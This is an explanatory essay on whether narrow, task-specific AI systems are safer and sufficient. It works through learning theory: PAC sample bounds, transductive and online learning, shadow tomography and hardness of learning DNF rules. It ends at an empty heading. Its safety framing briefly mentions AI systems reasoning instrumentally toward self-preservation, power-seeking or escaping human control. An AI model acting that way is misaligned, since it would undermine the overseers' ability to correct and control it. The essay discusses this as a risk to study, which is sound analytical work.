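# Are narrow, task-specific AI systems safer and sufficient? The case from learning theory

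## What is being claimed when narrow AI is called safer and sufficient?

Narrow AI does one task or a small fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess or spotting cancer in a scan. General AI does a wide, open-ended range of tasks on request. The best-known AI systems of the 2020s are general, and some researchers think this is a mistake. They argue that a collection of narrow systems would be safer, because a system with knowledge of only its own task lacks the knowledge it would need to scheme, and would still provide most of what people want from AI.

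Biology offers a clear example of each kind. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape helps explain what it does. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, only predicts these shapes. It takes the sequence of a chain, together with the sequences of related proteins, and returns the position of every atom except the hydrogens. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its training on a public archive of structures determined in laboratories, and then also on the more confident of its own predictions for about 350,000 further sequences. In a blind test in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable its prediction is for each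 part of the chain. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, August 2026) reports that DeepMind has since dissolved the team, having largely finished the job it set itself. The prediction server is still running.

Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's general assistant, the kind people use to write code and letters but can also ask about proteins. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, gave it only protein sequences and no tools. On 12 proteins with no close match among older published structures, it correctly labelled the local structure type of 76% of the amino acids, against 57% for repeating the best single guess throughout. When Mungall and Joachimiak changed one amino acid at the working site of an enzyme, the assistant called only 3 of 58 such mutants active, but it called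 all 58 active when they made the same kind of change elsewhere in the chain. They did not run AlphaFold on their proteins, so these results don't show which system is better. Unlike AlphaFold, though, the assistant gave its wrong answers with as much confidence as its right ones.

A general assistant can also use the specialist's tools. In Shanehsazzadeh (2026), *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, two other Claude models designed small proteins to bind to chosen targets. They had a long protocol, a cloud computing budget and 24 to 48 hours. They chose where on each target to bind, installed open-source design and structure-prediction programs, ran them and ranked the results. Humans had no input into any design decision. Of 1,320 designs that laboratories could measure reliably, 354 bound.

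The distinction between narrow and general systems is also becoming less clear because general models are learning specialized tasks, so it matters exactly what "narrow" means. In *RumiFold*, Lu and Bau (2026) taught a chat model to predict protein structures itself, with accuracy comparable to that of some dedicated predictors. *Calpha* (2026) describes a project to make structure prediction a native ability of a general language model.

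### Four senses of "narrow"

A system may be narrow in the services it offers. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, and call the system specialised if the number is small. They admit that the count depends on how the tasks are described. A language model that translates posts on a social platform might be doing "social media", "translation", or prediction of the next fragment of text. They also stress that a system with one service may be very large. A recommender that only suggests content can contain trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They compare such a system to a large company, which may sell a single product and still need accountants and a personnel department.

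A system can instead be called narrow because of its training data. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) uses roughly this test. Developers of a task-specific system start from an intended task, express it as inputs paired with correct answers, and train the system to reproduce those answers. On this definition, a general-purpose model stays general-purpose even after developers tune it for one job. Suppose an insurer tunes a large language model to sort claims and allows no other use. The model offers one service, but much of what it learned came from broad data.

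AI systems also differ in how much they know about the world. A world model is an internal predictor of what happens next, given the current state and an action; a general world model covers many domains, including people, institutions and the system itself. AlphaFold's knowledge is deep but limited to one domain. Its designers built in facts of geometry, for example that the distances among three points must be able to form a triangle, but nothing about laboratories or the people in them. Some advocates of specialisation want future systems to perform narrow tasks but have broad knowledge. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) presents AlphaFold as a model of what specialisation achieves, but argues that future specialists should acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data and plan with world models, so that they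 can learn new tasks quickly.

Finally, a system may be narrow in that it pursues no goals. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. A chess program that searches through possible moves is an agent whose goal is to win, though its knowledge is limited to the board. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals but would estimate the probability of any answer to any question, which requires very broad knowledge. The paper concedes that a user could easily undo this kind of narrowness by repeatedly asking the system what to do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back what happened.

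### What learning theory measures

The argument for narrow AI starts from a mathematical claim about what is easy to learn. Understanding that claim takes some learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computation learning requires. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains the basic terms with papayas. A learner tastes some papayas and records the colour, softness and taste of each one as an example. From these examples, the learner produces a hypothesis, a rule that predicts from a papaya's colour and softness whether it tastes good. The error of the hypothesis is the share of new papayas it gets wrong, assuming they come from the same source as the old ones. The learner picks the hypothesis from a hypothesis class, a set of candidate rules fixed in advance.

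The learner might happen to taste an odd batch, so no finite number of tastings can guarantee a good rule. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a more modest standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Approximately correct" means the error is at most some small number ε. "Probably" means the learner achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is also small. The sample complexity is the number of examples this takes.

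For a finite class the calculation is short. Suppose that one of the candidates is exactly right, and that the learner returns any candidate that fits all m examples. A bad candidate, with error above ε, fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class H contains |H| candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

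m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

*The PAC Model*, a university lecture, gives this rate for finite classes. The logarithm helps a great deal because squaring the number of candidates only doubles ln |H|.

Some numbers make it less abstract. Say that each papaya has ten yes-or-no features, and the learner wants at most 5% error with 99% confidence. Suppose first that every candidate rule has the form "tasty if these features are present and those are absent". Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 candidates, and 312 examples are enough. Now let every conceivable rule be a candidate. There are 2^1024 of them, and the formula asks for about 14,300 examples. If the possible papayas are infinitely many and the rules still unrestricted, no finite number of examples is enough in the worst case. (Some infinite classes are learnable all the same. For them the logarithm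 gives way to a measure called the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way.)

Learning is easy in this example because the hypothesis class is small, which amounts to a strong assumption about what the answer can look like. A system that offers few services does not necessarily have a small hypothesis class. Translating any sentence from Finnish into Korean is one service, but the class of rules that could do it well is enormous.

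The formula also covers only the number of examples needed, not the computing time. For some classes, nobody knows a way to find a candidate that fits the examples much faster than by trying the candidates one by one. With a good cipher, for example, a few pages of text and their encrypted version usually contain enough information to determine the key, but no feasible amount of computing will find it. Data and computation therefore set separate limits on learning, and needing less of one doesn't necessarily mean needing less of the other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this distinction to defend their position. They grant that there is a statistical case for learning from many kinds of data together, but object that it doesn't account for the computing required.

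So far, the learner has had to find a rule that covers all papayas, but a shopper holding three papayas only needs a verdict on each of those three. Each verdict answers a query, which is one particular question put to the learner. In transductive learning, the learner labels the given cases without having to produce a rule for the rest. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of learning theory, advised people with a specific problem like the shopper's not to solve a more general one as an intermediate step.

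### The argument in four premises

Advocates of narrow AI put the case in different ways, and few of them set out every step. Written out in full, it looks like this:

1. Particular questions are easier to answer than general functions are to learn.
2. Narrow systems can therefore do without a general world model.
3. Without a general world model, instrumental reasoning does not arise.
4. Narrow systems give enough of the benefits of AI, and can hold their own against general ones.

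Instrumental reasoning means choosing an intermediate aim because it helps with a further goal. Safety researchers worry about it because some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, help with almost any goal.

Premises 1 to 3 together support the claim that narrow systems are safer, and premise 4 supports the claim that they are sufficient. But "narrow" describes different things in different premises: the question put to a learner in premise 1, the knowledge inside a system in premise 2, and mostly the services on offer in premise 4. The whole argument therefore applies only to systems that are narrow in all of these ways. The insurer's claims sorter offers one service, but it may still contain a great deal of knowledge about people and institutions, so premise 3 gives no assurance about it.

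Premise 1 can be proved or disproved for a given hypothesis class, because a theorem can establish whether answering queries takes fewer examples or less time than learning the whole function. We need evidence from practice to tell whether real tasks resemble that class.

Proofs also bear on premise 2, but only on part of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to generalise to a wide range of tasks must have a model of its environment encoded in its behaviour, so training such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model. Advocates of narrow AI need something like the converse, that an agent with few tasks can do without such a model. Even a proof of that would not fully establish premise 2, because a system can learn things its task does not require. Finding out whether it has done so requires examining trained systems.

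Karl von Wendt, who wants AI development to turn away from general systems, states premise 3 clearly. Von Wendt writes that AlphaFold "doesn't need a general world model that includes itself", and so will never become self-aware or seek power and self-preservation. Von Wendt makes an exception for specialised systems trained to pursue such aims, such as military systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the weaker claim that narrow systems such as protein predictors are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. If a system lacked that knowledge but could still reason its way to a smaller intermediate aim within its own domain, von Wendt's claim would be false and the weaker one true. The evidence here is partly conceptual, from analysing what instrumental reasoning requires, and the rest has to come from experiments on agents that know only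 a small domain.

The evidence for premise 4 consists of test scores, costs, and what developers and customers choose. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to outperform general systems, because a system with limited resources does better at one task if it doesn't spend them on others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* agrees that specialists can be ahead in their own domains, but attributes the generality of the leading systems to how much learning systems benefit from exposure to many tasks and fields. A system can also be good enough without being competitive. Von Wendt accepts that a network of narrow systems would be no match for a self-improving general system and might cost more to build, but still thinks it would give people a much better world than today's. Eric Drexler's proposal to organise AI as a set of services, and later proposals for "Tool AI", likewise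 depend on narrow systems being useful enough and on developers being willing not to build more general ones. The protein-design campaigns that Shanehsazzadeh reports can support either side, because specialised programs generated the designs and predicted their structures, while a general system decided which programs to use and what to do with the results.

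## Does answering known questions take less data than learning the whole function?

Premise 1, that answering particular questions is easier than learning a general function, is the idea behind Vapnik's maxim that one shouldn't solve a more general problem first. Vapnik (2006), in *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, draws three rules from the maxim. First, someone who needs a rule for spotting tasty papayas shouldn't start by estimating how common every kind of papaya is. Second, someone who only needs verdicts on particular papayas shouldn't start by looking for a rule. Third, someone who wants to act well shouldn't assume that doing so requires predicting well. The third rule concerns agents, which raise separate problems. The first two are claims about learning from data, and mathematicians have tested both.

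In Vapnik's account of transductive learning, the learner sees the unlabelled cases along with the labelled examples, and must label those cases with as few errors as possible. There is reason to expect this to be easier than finding a rule for all possible papayas. There may be infinitely many such rules, but the learner can treat any two that agree on the papayas it has been given as the same rule, so it has only finitely many to choose from.

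Vapnik also had experimental results. In a 2001 drug-discovery contest, competitors had 1,909 labelled molecules and had to classify 634 more, with each molecule described by 139,351 yes-or-no features. The winner reached 68.1% accuracy. A support vector machine, a program that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, reached 74.5%, and a transductive version, which also used the 634 unlabelled molecules in training, reached 82.3%. In a text-sorting task, the same change cut errors from 30% to 15%. But the transductive program still produced a boundary through the whole space of molecules, which could classify a 635th molecule as well. The gain therefore probably came from using the unlabelled cases, and it isn't evidence that skipping the general rule reduces the data needed.

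### One condition, a million conditions, every condition

The maxim works best for frequencies. Suppose a health survey records 30 yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they smoke and whether they are over sixty. There are 2^30 possible combinations, a little over a billion. A researcher wants to know what share of the population meets one condition, say smokers over sixty without diabetes, and will accept an error of 0.05 either way with 95% confidence. The researcher draws n records at random and reports the share among them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, caps the chance of missing by more than ε at 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this cap to δ gives

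n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

which comes to 738 records when ε and δ are both 0.05. The number of facts per person doesn't appear in the formula, so with 300 facts the answer would still be 738.

If the researcher writes down a million conditions before drawing any records, the same records can serve for all of them. Giving each condition a millionth of the permitted 5% chance of failure keeps the total within 5%. The 2 in the formula becomes 2,000,000, and n rises to 3,501.

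Learning the whole distribution, by contrast, means being ready for any condition, including arbitrary sets of combinations that nobody could describe in a sentence. *Shadow Tomography of Quantum States* (Aaronson, 2017) gives the number of records needed for a distribution over D possibilities and a worst-case list of M conditions. It is on the order of min(D, log M)/ε², which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When the list includes every condition, that is about 2^30/0.05², or 4 × 10^11 records, which is around fifty for every person alive.

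The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of questions. Going from one question to a million multiplied it by less than five. There are 3^30, or about 206 trillion, conditions that require some of the facts, forbid others and ignore the rest, and 7,330 records are enough for all of them. Someone must be able to specify the questions before the data come in, but a compact description of a huge family will do. This only partly supports the case for narrow AI. Vapnik was right that nobody should estimate the whole distribution to answer one question, but a system that answers trillions of questions specified in advance saves nearly as much data as a system that answers one.

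The example's tolerance of 0.05 is also lenient, because most of the billion individual combinations are so rare that "about zero" is an acceptable answer. The researcher learns about broad groups from the 738 records, but next to nothing about any particular kind of person.

### When each question depends on earlier answers

The calculation assumed that the researcher fixed the list of questions in advance. In practice, people look at some answers before choosing the next question. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can make answers unreliable even when the sample was adequate for a fixed list.

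To see how, suppose that one of the 30 facts is whether the person was born in an even-numbered minute, which is unrelated to the other 29. From those 29 facts the researcher makes up a thousand yes-or-no tests, each unrelated to the others and passed by half the population. Using the 3,501 records, the researcher asks how often each test matches the birth-minute fact. The true answer is 50% every time, and the sample's answers are typically off by less than a percentage point. The researcher then reverses each test that matched less than half the time, lets all thousand tests vote, and asks one more question: how often does the majority match the birth-minute fact? The true answer is still 50%, but in the sample it is about 66%, because the researcher built this question from a thousand small chance deviations in these particular records.

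The known remedies come from differential privacy, a set of methods for analysing data in a way that depends as little as possible on any single record. One of them is to add a little noise to each answer. According to Chen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026), in *Online Shadow Tomography Matching the Classical Bounds*, the best known methods can answer m adaptive questions with a number of records on the order of

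√m/ε² or log(m)·√(log D)/ε³,

whichever is smaller. For a million questions about the 30 facts, ignoring constant factors, these come to about 400,000 and 500,000. The same rough reckoning gives about 5,500 for a million questions fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues also cite lower bounds which suggest that the adaptive rates are close to the best possible.

Without a list of questions, the researcher needs about seventy times as many records here. The total, 400,000, is still about a million times fewer than the whole distribution requires. The researcher doesn't have to choose the questions in advance, as long as there is some limit on how many there will be.

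### Why knowing the case hardly helps in PAC learning

Frequencies are averages over a population. When a learner must label individual cases instead, knowing the question in advance hardly reduces the data it needs.

Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, compares the two ways of learning through a simple game. An adversary picks n papayas and labels them so that some rule in the hypothesis class fits perfectly (the realizable case). One of the labels is then hidden at random. The learner sees all the other labels, along with the colour and softness of the papaya whose label is missing, and must predict the missing label. Its error is the probability of a wrong prediction under the adversary's worst choice of papayas. A PAC learner, by contrast, has to commit to a rule before seeing the next papaya. Dughmi explains that, despite this restriction, the PAC learner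 needs no more examples, up to low-order factors.

A procedure that can label any one papaya on request is already a rule for all papayas. Given the training examples and a new papaya, it returns a label, and this defines a function even if nobody ever works out most of its values. If all the papayas come at random from one source, any of them could equally well have been the new one, so the function's average error on a new papaya is no worse than the procedure's error when the hidden label is chosen at random. PAC learning requires high confidence as well as a low average error. For most natural ways of scoring errors, reaching that confidence takes on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/δ) extra examples.

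The equivalence can fail if the learner has to output a member of the hypothesis class, because the resulting function may not belong to that class. It can also fail when the learner has to label several cases at once.

Dughmi's graphs show what limits both kinds of learner. Each dot is one way the class could label the n papayas, and a line joins any two dots that differ on exactly one papaya. When one label is hidden at random, the visible labels fit either one dot, so the answer is certain, or two joined dots, so the learner has to choose. A learner therefore amounts to an arrow on every line, pointing to the dot it would pick. It is wrong when the arrow points away from the true labelling. Its worst-case error is the largest number of arrows leaving any one dot, divided by n.

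If three papayas are ranked by softness and every rule in the class has the form "tasty if softer than some threshold", the possible labellings are that none are tasty, the softest one is, the two softest are, or all three are. These form a chain of four dots joined by three lines. If the lines become arrows that all point the same way along the chain, at most one arrow leaves each dot, so the worst-case error is 1/3. With n papayas it is 1/n. If the class instead allows every labelling of the three papayas, the dots become the 8 corners of a cube with 12 edges. An average of 1.5 arrows then leave each corner, so no learner can get its worst-case error below one half, which is what random guessing achieves.

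The paper's name comes from another way of drawing the graph, with all the labellings that have one blank on the left and all the complete labellings on the right. The learner matches each blanked labelling with one way of filling it in. Each complete labelling has n blanked versions, and for an error of at most ε, it must be matched with at least (1 − ε)n of them. Learning is hard when many complete labellings share the same blanked versions, since each blanked version can be matched with only one of them. Knowing which papaya the question is about doesn't reduce this overlap, because the position of the blank already identifies the papaya.

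Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) observe in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* that in some of the hardest cases in PAC learning, the learner already knows exactly how the papayas are distributed and lacks only their labels, so more unlabelled papayas can't help. Vapnik's molecule example doesn't contradict this, because these are worst cases, and real molecules may fall into clusters that make unlabelled examples informative.

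The answer was less clear in the agnostic case, where no rule in the class has to fit perfectly and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best one. Dughmi could not rule out that one kind of learner needs 1/ε times as much data as the other, which would be twenty times as much for an error of 0.05. But the gap that looked plausible would have counted against Vapnik's maxim, because the transductive learner would have needed more data. The adversary in the transductive game picks the exact papayas instead of a source of papayas, and this can make a learner fail if it just takes the best-fitting rule. When several rules fit the visible labels equally well, the learner may choose one that is right everywhere except on the hidden papaya, no matter which label is randomly hidden.

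Earlier work had already ruled out the gap for two labels. *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transduction* (Dewasurendra, 2026) ruled it out for any number of labels, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a learner that ignores about a quarter of the labels it can see. The hidden case is then like any other in a large block of cases whose labels the learner hasn't used, so the usual statistical arguments apply. No general result yet covers every way of scoring errors.

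### Where the saving is real

In online learning, cases need not come from a fixed source. Papayas arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts whether each is tasty, then finds out. An adversary picks both the papayas and the answers, and may choose each answer after hearing the prediction, as long as some rule in the class fits all the answers so far. The learner is judged by its total number of mistakes.

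The Littlestone dimension d measures how many mistakes the adversary can force. It is defined using a tree of papayas in which the answer about each one determines which comes next. If every route through the tree fits some rule in the class, the adversary can contradict the learner at each step. The deepest such tree has d steps. Littlestone proved in 1987 that the best learner makes exactly d mistakes in the worst case. For example, suppose 1,023 papayas are ranked by softness, with an unknown threshold somewhere among them. The adversary shows the middle one and contradicts the learner, then repeats this with the middle one of the half that is still undecided. It can do this for 10 steps, so d is 10.

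In the transductive version, the adversary has to announce the whole sequence of papayas before the first prediction. Seeing the sequence in advance doesn't help the learner when the rule is a softness threshold. The adversary announces the middle papaya, then the two quarter points, then the four points halfway between those, and so on. At each level only one papaya is still undecided when its turn comes, and the learner gets that one wrong, so it still makes 10 mistakes.

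For other classes the list does help, and Chase and colleagues settled how much. It can reduce the number of mistakes to about √d for some classes, but no further for any class. If d is 10,000, that means on the order of 100 mistakes at best. The question had been open for thirty years. Before their result, the largest known saving was one third, and the best proven lower bound on mistakes was only about log d, from Hanneke, Moran and Shafer's *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023).

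The proof of the floor is about an adversary who has to be patient. At the start there are 2^d rules in play, one for each route through the tree. An adversary who always contradicts the learner may waste this supply. If just one surviving rule gives the answer that would embarrass the learner, and the adversary sides with it, only that rule is left and there will be no more mistakes. So the adversary contradicts the learner only if doing so keeps at least a 2^(−√d) share of the surviving rules, and otherwise gives the majority answer. Chase and colleagues show how to choose a sequence, about 2^√d papayas long, that always ends with a single survivor. The majority answers barely shrink the supply. Each forced mistake divides it by at most 2^√d, and it has to fall from 2^d to 1, so there must be about √d mistakes. With d = 100, this means going from 2^100 to 1 in steps of at most 2^10, which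 takes ten steps. (The exponents hide constants.)

To show that some class reaches the lower bound, Chase and colleagues start from a game in which a player guesses the digits of a number between 0 and 63 one by one. If the number is written in binary, it has six digits, and an adversary can make every guess wrong. If it is instead written as a row of 64 digits that are all 0 except for a single 1, the player can learn the same number with at most one mistake by always guessing 0.

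The class works the same way, with one rule for each route through a tree of depth d. The route fixes the rule's labels along it, and each label elsewhere is 1 with probability 2^(−√d) and 0 otherwise. The learner can safely guess 0 off the route, and each label it sees narrows down which rule is the true one. After roughly 2^√d labels, only about 2^√d rules remain. The learner then follows the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake at least halves their number, so the learner can make only about √d more mistakes.

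The adversary's best reply is to put papayas from the true route near the start, before the learner has seen enough labels for papayas off that route. But because the learner has the list in advance, it can look ahead at the early papayas that might still lie on the route. Where possible, it makes the prediction that would rule out at least a third of them if wrong. It can make only about √d such mistakes before none are left.

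The learner gains from knowing the sequence in advance, not just from the adversary being unable to change it partway through. Chase and colleagues also consider an adversary who must fix the sequence beforehand but can keep it secret. This adversary can still force a deterministic learner to make d mistakes, by simulating the learner and working out which papayas it will get wrong.

However, this class was constructed to make a mathematical point. Its domain has roughly 2^d cases, and a much more natural class, the softness threshold, gets no saving. The theorem therefore proves that premise 1 can hold for labelling tasks, but doesn't make it likely to hold for translation or cancer scans. It is also unknown whether any fast algorithm can achieve the saving. *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, polynomially many calls to a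 standard rule-fitting routine can't match the mistake bound of majority voting.

### Predicting measurements without reconstructing the state

The largest saving comes from quantum physics, in a problem that generalises the health survey. Physicists describe the state of n qubits, the units of a quantum computer, with a table of D rows and D columns, where D = 2^n. If the table is zero off its diagonal, it is a probability distribution over D possibilities, like the distribution of the 30 facts. A yes-or-no measurement then corresponds to a condition in the survey, and a copy of the state corresponds to a record.

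Reconstructing the full table takes on the order of D² copies of the state. When Aaronson wrote, the record for a full reconstruction was 10 qubits, and it had taken millions of measurements. Aaronson posed a less demanding task, in which the learner is given a list of M yes-or-no measurements and estimates, to within ε, the probability that each one comes out "yes". This is called shadow tomography because the learner recovers only the shadow that the state casts on the listed measurements.

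The researcher could reuse the same survey records for every condition, but copies of a quantum state are harder to reuse because measuring a copy disturbs it. Using fresh copies for each measurement would require copies in proportion to M, which is infeasible if M is also exponentially large. But Aaronson proved that on the order of log⁴(M)·log(D)/ε⁴ copies are enough, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

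The procedure starts from a guess that represents complete ignorance. It searches the list for a measurement on which the current guess is badly wrong, corrects the guess, and repeats. About log D corrections are enough, because the true state makes up at least a 1/D share of the initial guess and each correction shrinks the other parts by a constant factor. It is hard to find these measurements without destroying the copies of the state. Aaronson does it with a test of whether the guess is badly wrong on any measurement in a group. The procedure applies this test to half the list, then to half of what remains, and so on until it finds one such measurement.

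Later work has greatly reduced the number of copies needed. Grewal, Pelecanos and colleagues (2026), in *Pretty good shadow tomography*, prove that about log(M)·log(M/δ)/ε² copies are enough, however large the state is. AI models produced the proofs. Jeronimo, Huang and Liu independently reached the same bound in *Dimension-Free Polylogarithmic Quantum Shadow Tomography* (2026). For 30 qubits, a million measurements and the survey's standard of accuracy, the bound is roughly 100,000 copies, ignoring constants, while full reconstruction would take about 5 × 10^20. The methods of Chen and colleagues also answer adaptive questions about quantum states at the best known rates for ordinary data like the survey's.

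The saving depends on tolerating some error. The exact answers to certain lists of about D² measurements would determine the state completely, so a learner that could answer them precisely enough could also reconstruct the state. Aaronson points out that this would require errors far smaller than 1/D, and at that precision the factors of 1/ε eliminate the saving.

These bounds also cover only the number of copies needed. Grewal and colleagues prove that a suitable measurement exists but don't describe one explicitly. Aaronson's procedure is explicit, but in the worst case it needs a quantum circuit whose size grows as a power of both M and D, and D is already about a billion for 30 qubits.

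## Does answering known questions take less computation?

Learning a rule can take an impractical amount of computing time even when there is enough data to identify it. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives an extreme case in which the hypothesis class is all logic circuits of moderate size. This class covers more or less every yes-or-no rule that a short, fast program could apply. A manageable number of examples is enough to pick out a good circuit, but finding one that fits them is often computationally hard.

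Premise 1, that answering particular questions is easier than learning a general function, could therefore hold for computing time even where it fails for data. It sometimes does, because having to write down a rule can add to the computation that learning requires.

### The cost of writing down a rule

In proper learning, the learner must return a rule of the same form as the true one, while in improper learning it may return anything that predicts well and is quick to apply. The standard example of the difference uses a three-term DNF ("disjunctive normal form"), which is an OR of three ANDs. For instance, if each papaya has 100 yes-or-no features, the rule might be that a papaya is tasty if it is orange and soft, or heavy and fragrant, or spotted and not green.

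A proper learner has to find three descriptions that together cover every tasty papaya in the sample and none of the bad ones. This can be as hard as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. To represent a map as papayas, we assign each country its own feature. Each country gets a tasty papaya that lacks only that country's feature, and each border gets a bad papaya that lacks only the features of the two countries it separates. A description that covers the tasty papayas of two neighbouring countries can't require either missing feature and can't forbid any feature, so it also covers the bad papaya for their border. Neighbouring countries therefore need different descriptions, just as they need different colours. Three-colouring is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem intractable. *From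 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the resulting theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm properly learns rules with three or more descriptions unless all those problems have fast randomised solutions.

An improper learner can avoid the problem by rewriting the rule as a checklist. Each item takes one trait from each description, for example "orange, heavy or spotted", and a papaya is tasty if it passes every item. The example rule becomes eight items. The learner starts with every possible item of up to three traits, about 1.3 million, and strikes out any that a tasty papaya in the sample fails. It never strikes out one of the eight true items, so every bad papaya still fails at least one item. A computer can do this quickly, and the resulting checklist predicts well, even if nobody can recover the three descriptions from it. But checklists form a larger hypothesis class, which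 raises the number of examples that guarantees success. For 5% error with 99% confidence, the formula for finite classes gives about 6,700 examples for the three descriptions and about 18 million for the checklist.

The method takes more computation as the number of descriptions grows. With ten instead of three, the initial list would have more than 10^16 items, and Servedio reports that four decades of work have produced no faster method for a fixed small number of descriptions. Using another format for the answer doesn't necessarily help. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (2019) proves that even rules with two descriptions remain NP-hard to learn if the learner must express its answer through a fixed number of weighted votes over the features.

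If the rule can have any number of descriptions, prediction itself seems to be hard. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) proves that such rules are hard to learn whatever format the hypothesis takes, assuming that a certain kind of random logic puzzle is hard. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) derives hardness from a different assumption, that very simple circuits can produce random-looking output. Labelling papayas on request doesn't avoid the problem because, as Servedio notes, the ability to predict accurately already defines a hypothesis. So a system can gain from having no hypothesis only if it answers some other kind of question.

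### Learning in order to reason

*Learning to Reason* (Khardon and Roth, 1994) studies questions about what holds in general, such as whether everyone who takes a certain drug has one of two illnesses. Traditionally, a system first learns a knowledge base, a set of logical statements describing its world, and then works out whether the queried statement follows from it. Either stage can be intractable. The paper instead judges the two stages by their combined result. It gives efficient algorithms for some cases where reasoning from a traditional knowledge base is intractable, and for others where nobody knew how to learn the knowledge base.

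*Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) describes how combining a hard reasoning task with a hard learning task can remove both difficulties. The reasoning task was to decide an NP-hard class of queries, and the learning task was to learn a DNF formula from random examples, which no known algorithm does efficiently. The combined system keeps the examples and checks the query against them.

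The health survey with 30 facts about each person shows why this is easy. To test the claim about the drug, a program searches the records for someone who takes it and has neither illness. Every fact is filled in, so each check is immediate. If more than 5% of the population were exceptions to the claim, 93 random records would include one with 99% probability. The program never has to discover the unknown DNF, which describes the combinations of facts that occur in the population. *Reasoning with Models* (Khardon and Roth, 1994) applies the same idea to reasoning alone by replacing the logical formula with a set of cases that satisfy it and restricting the queries.

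Real records usually have gaps. In *Learning to Reason with a Restricted View*, Khardon and Roth extended their approach to incomplete records, but found a trade-off among what the system can learn, how much help its information source provides, and the range of queries it can answer correctly.

### Proving the answer one example at a time

Juba handles gaps by adding a search for proofs. In one example, visitors to an aviary know that its birds fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time they see which birds eat fish, but they don't see any bird fly and can't recognise a penguin. They want to know whether nearly all the birds can fly.

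"Nearly all" has a precise meaning here. A statement is (1 − ε)-valid if it holds with probability at least 1 − ε for a case drawn at random. The visitors allow ε = 0.1 with a margin γ of 0.05 either way, and want 99% confidence. By Juba's bound, a one-sided version of the formula for the health survey, ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) examples are enough, which comes to 921 birds. The method then has four steps:

1. Record each bird as a partial example, with every fact marked true, false or unknown. Suppose that 880 of the birds don't eat fish and 41 do.
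2. Put each bird's known facts into the query and the background knowledge, and simplify. For a bird that doesn't eat fish, "penguins eat fish" becomes "this bird is not a penguin". For a bird that does, the same rule is already satisfied and drops out.
3. Search for a short proof of what remains of the query. For each of the 880, "it is a penguin or it flies" and "it is not a penguin" together prove that it flies. For the other 41 there is no proof.
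4. Accept the query if the share of failures is at most ε. Here it is 4.5%, so the answer is yes.

If fewer than 85% of the birds could fly, the method would reach this answer at most 1% of the time. The 41 failures aren't necessarily penguins, since herons eat fish too. Apart from sampling error, the method can only undercount the birds that can fly.

The supporting fact here is "the bird doesn't eat fish". The method never states this fact or evaluates whether it is a good rule. In a larger problem, the support might be a complicated combination of conditions that nobody has thought of. Juba proves that the method accepts with high probability whenever some supporting statements would complete a proof of the permitted kind and can be verified from the records to hold often enough. The running time is the number of examples multiplied by the time for one proof search.

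This avoids a known barrier in agnostic learning, where no rule in the class fits perfectly. A fast agnostic learner for single descriptions such as "orange and soft" would also give a fast learner for DNF rules with any number of descriptions. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (Belle and Juba, 2019) cites this as one reason why results on learning logical knowledge have been so discouraging. An agnostic learner has to find one rule that fits most of the examples, so it must work out which ones to treat as exceptions, and there are exponentially many ways to choose them. Juba's method doesn't have to choose, because it only adds up the results for each bird. If the supporting facts hold for a particular bird, they simplify to "true" and the proof works without them. If they don't, the bird may count as a failure.

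The hardness results still apply to anyone who needs a predictor, because they are about finding a rule. Juba's method answers yes or no about one statement, which is easier. A shopper who already has a rule for tasty papayas can use the method to test it against records, but the method won't find the rule.

The guarantee also requires that a proof exist and be simple enough to find. In one version, Juba measures simplicity by s, the number of intermediate statements that someone checking the proof must hold in memory at once. With n possible facts, the search time grows in proportion to n^(2(s−1)), so each additional statement held in memory multiplies it by n². The records must also show the supporting facts in a way that a program can check quickly. Juba shows that some condition of this sort is unavoidable, and that the most natural alternative, counting a statement as supported if it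 holds however the gaps in the records are filled, can be intractable to check.

### Recovering the rules behind an answer

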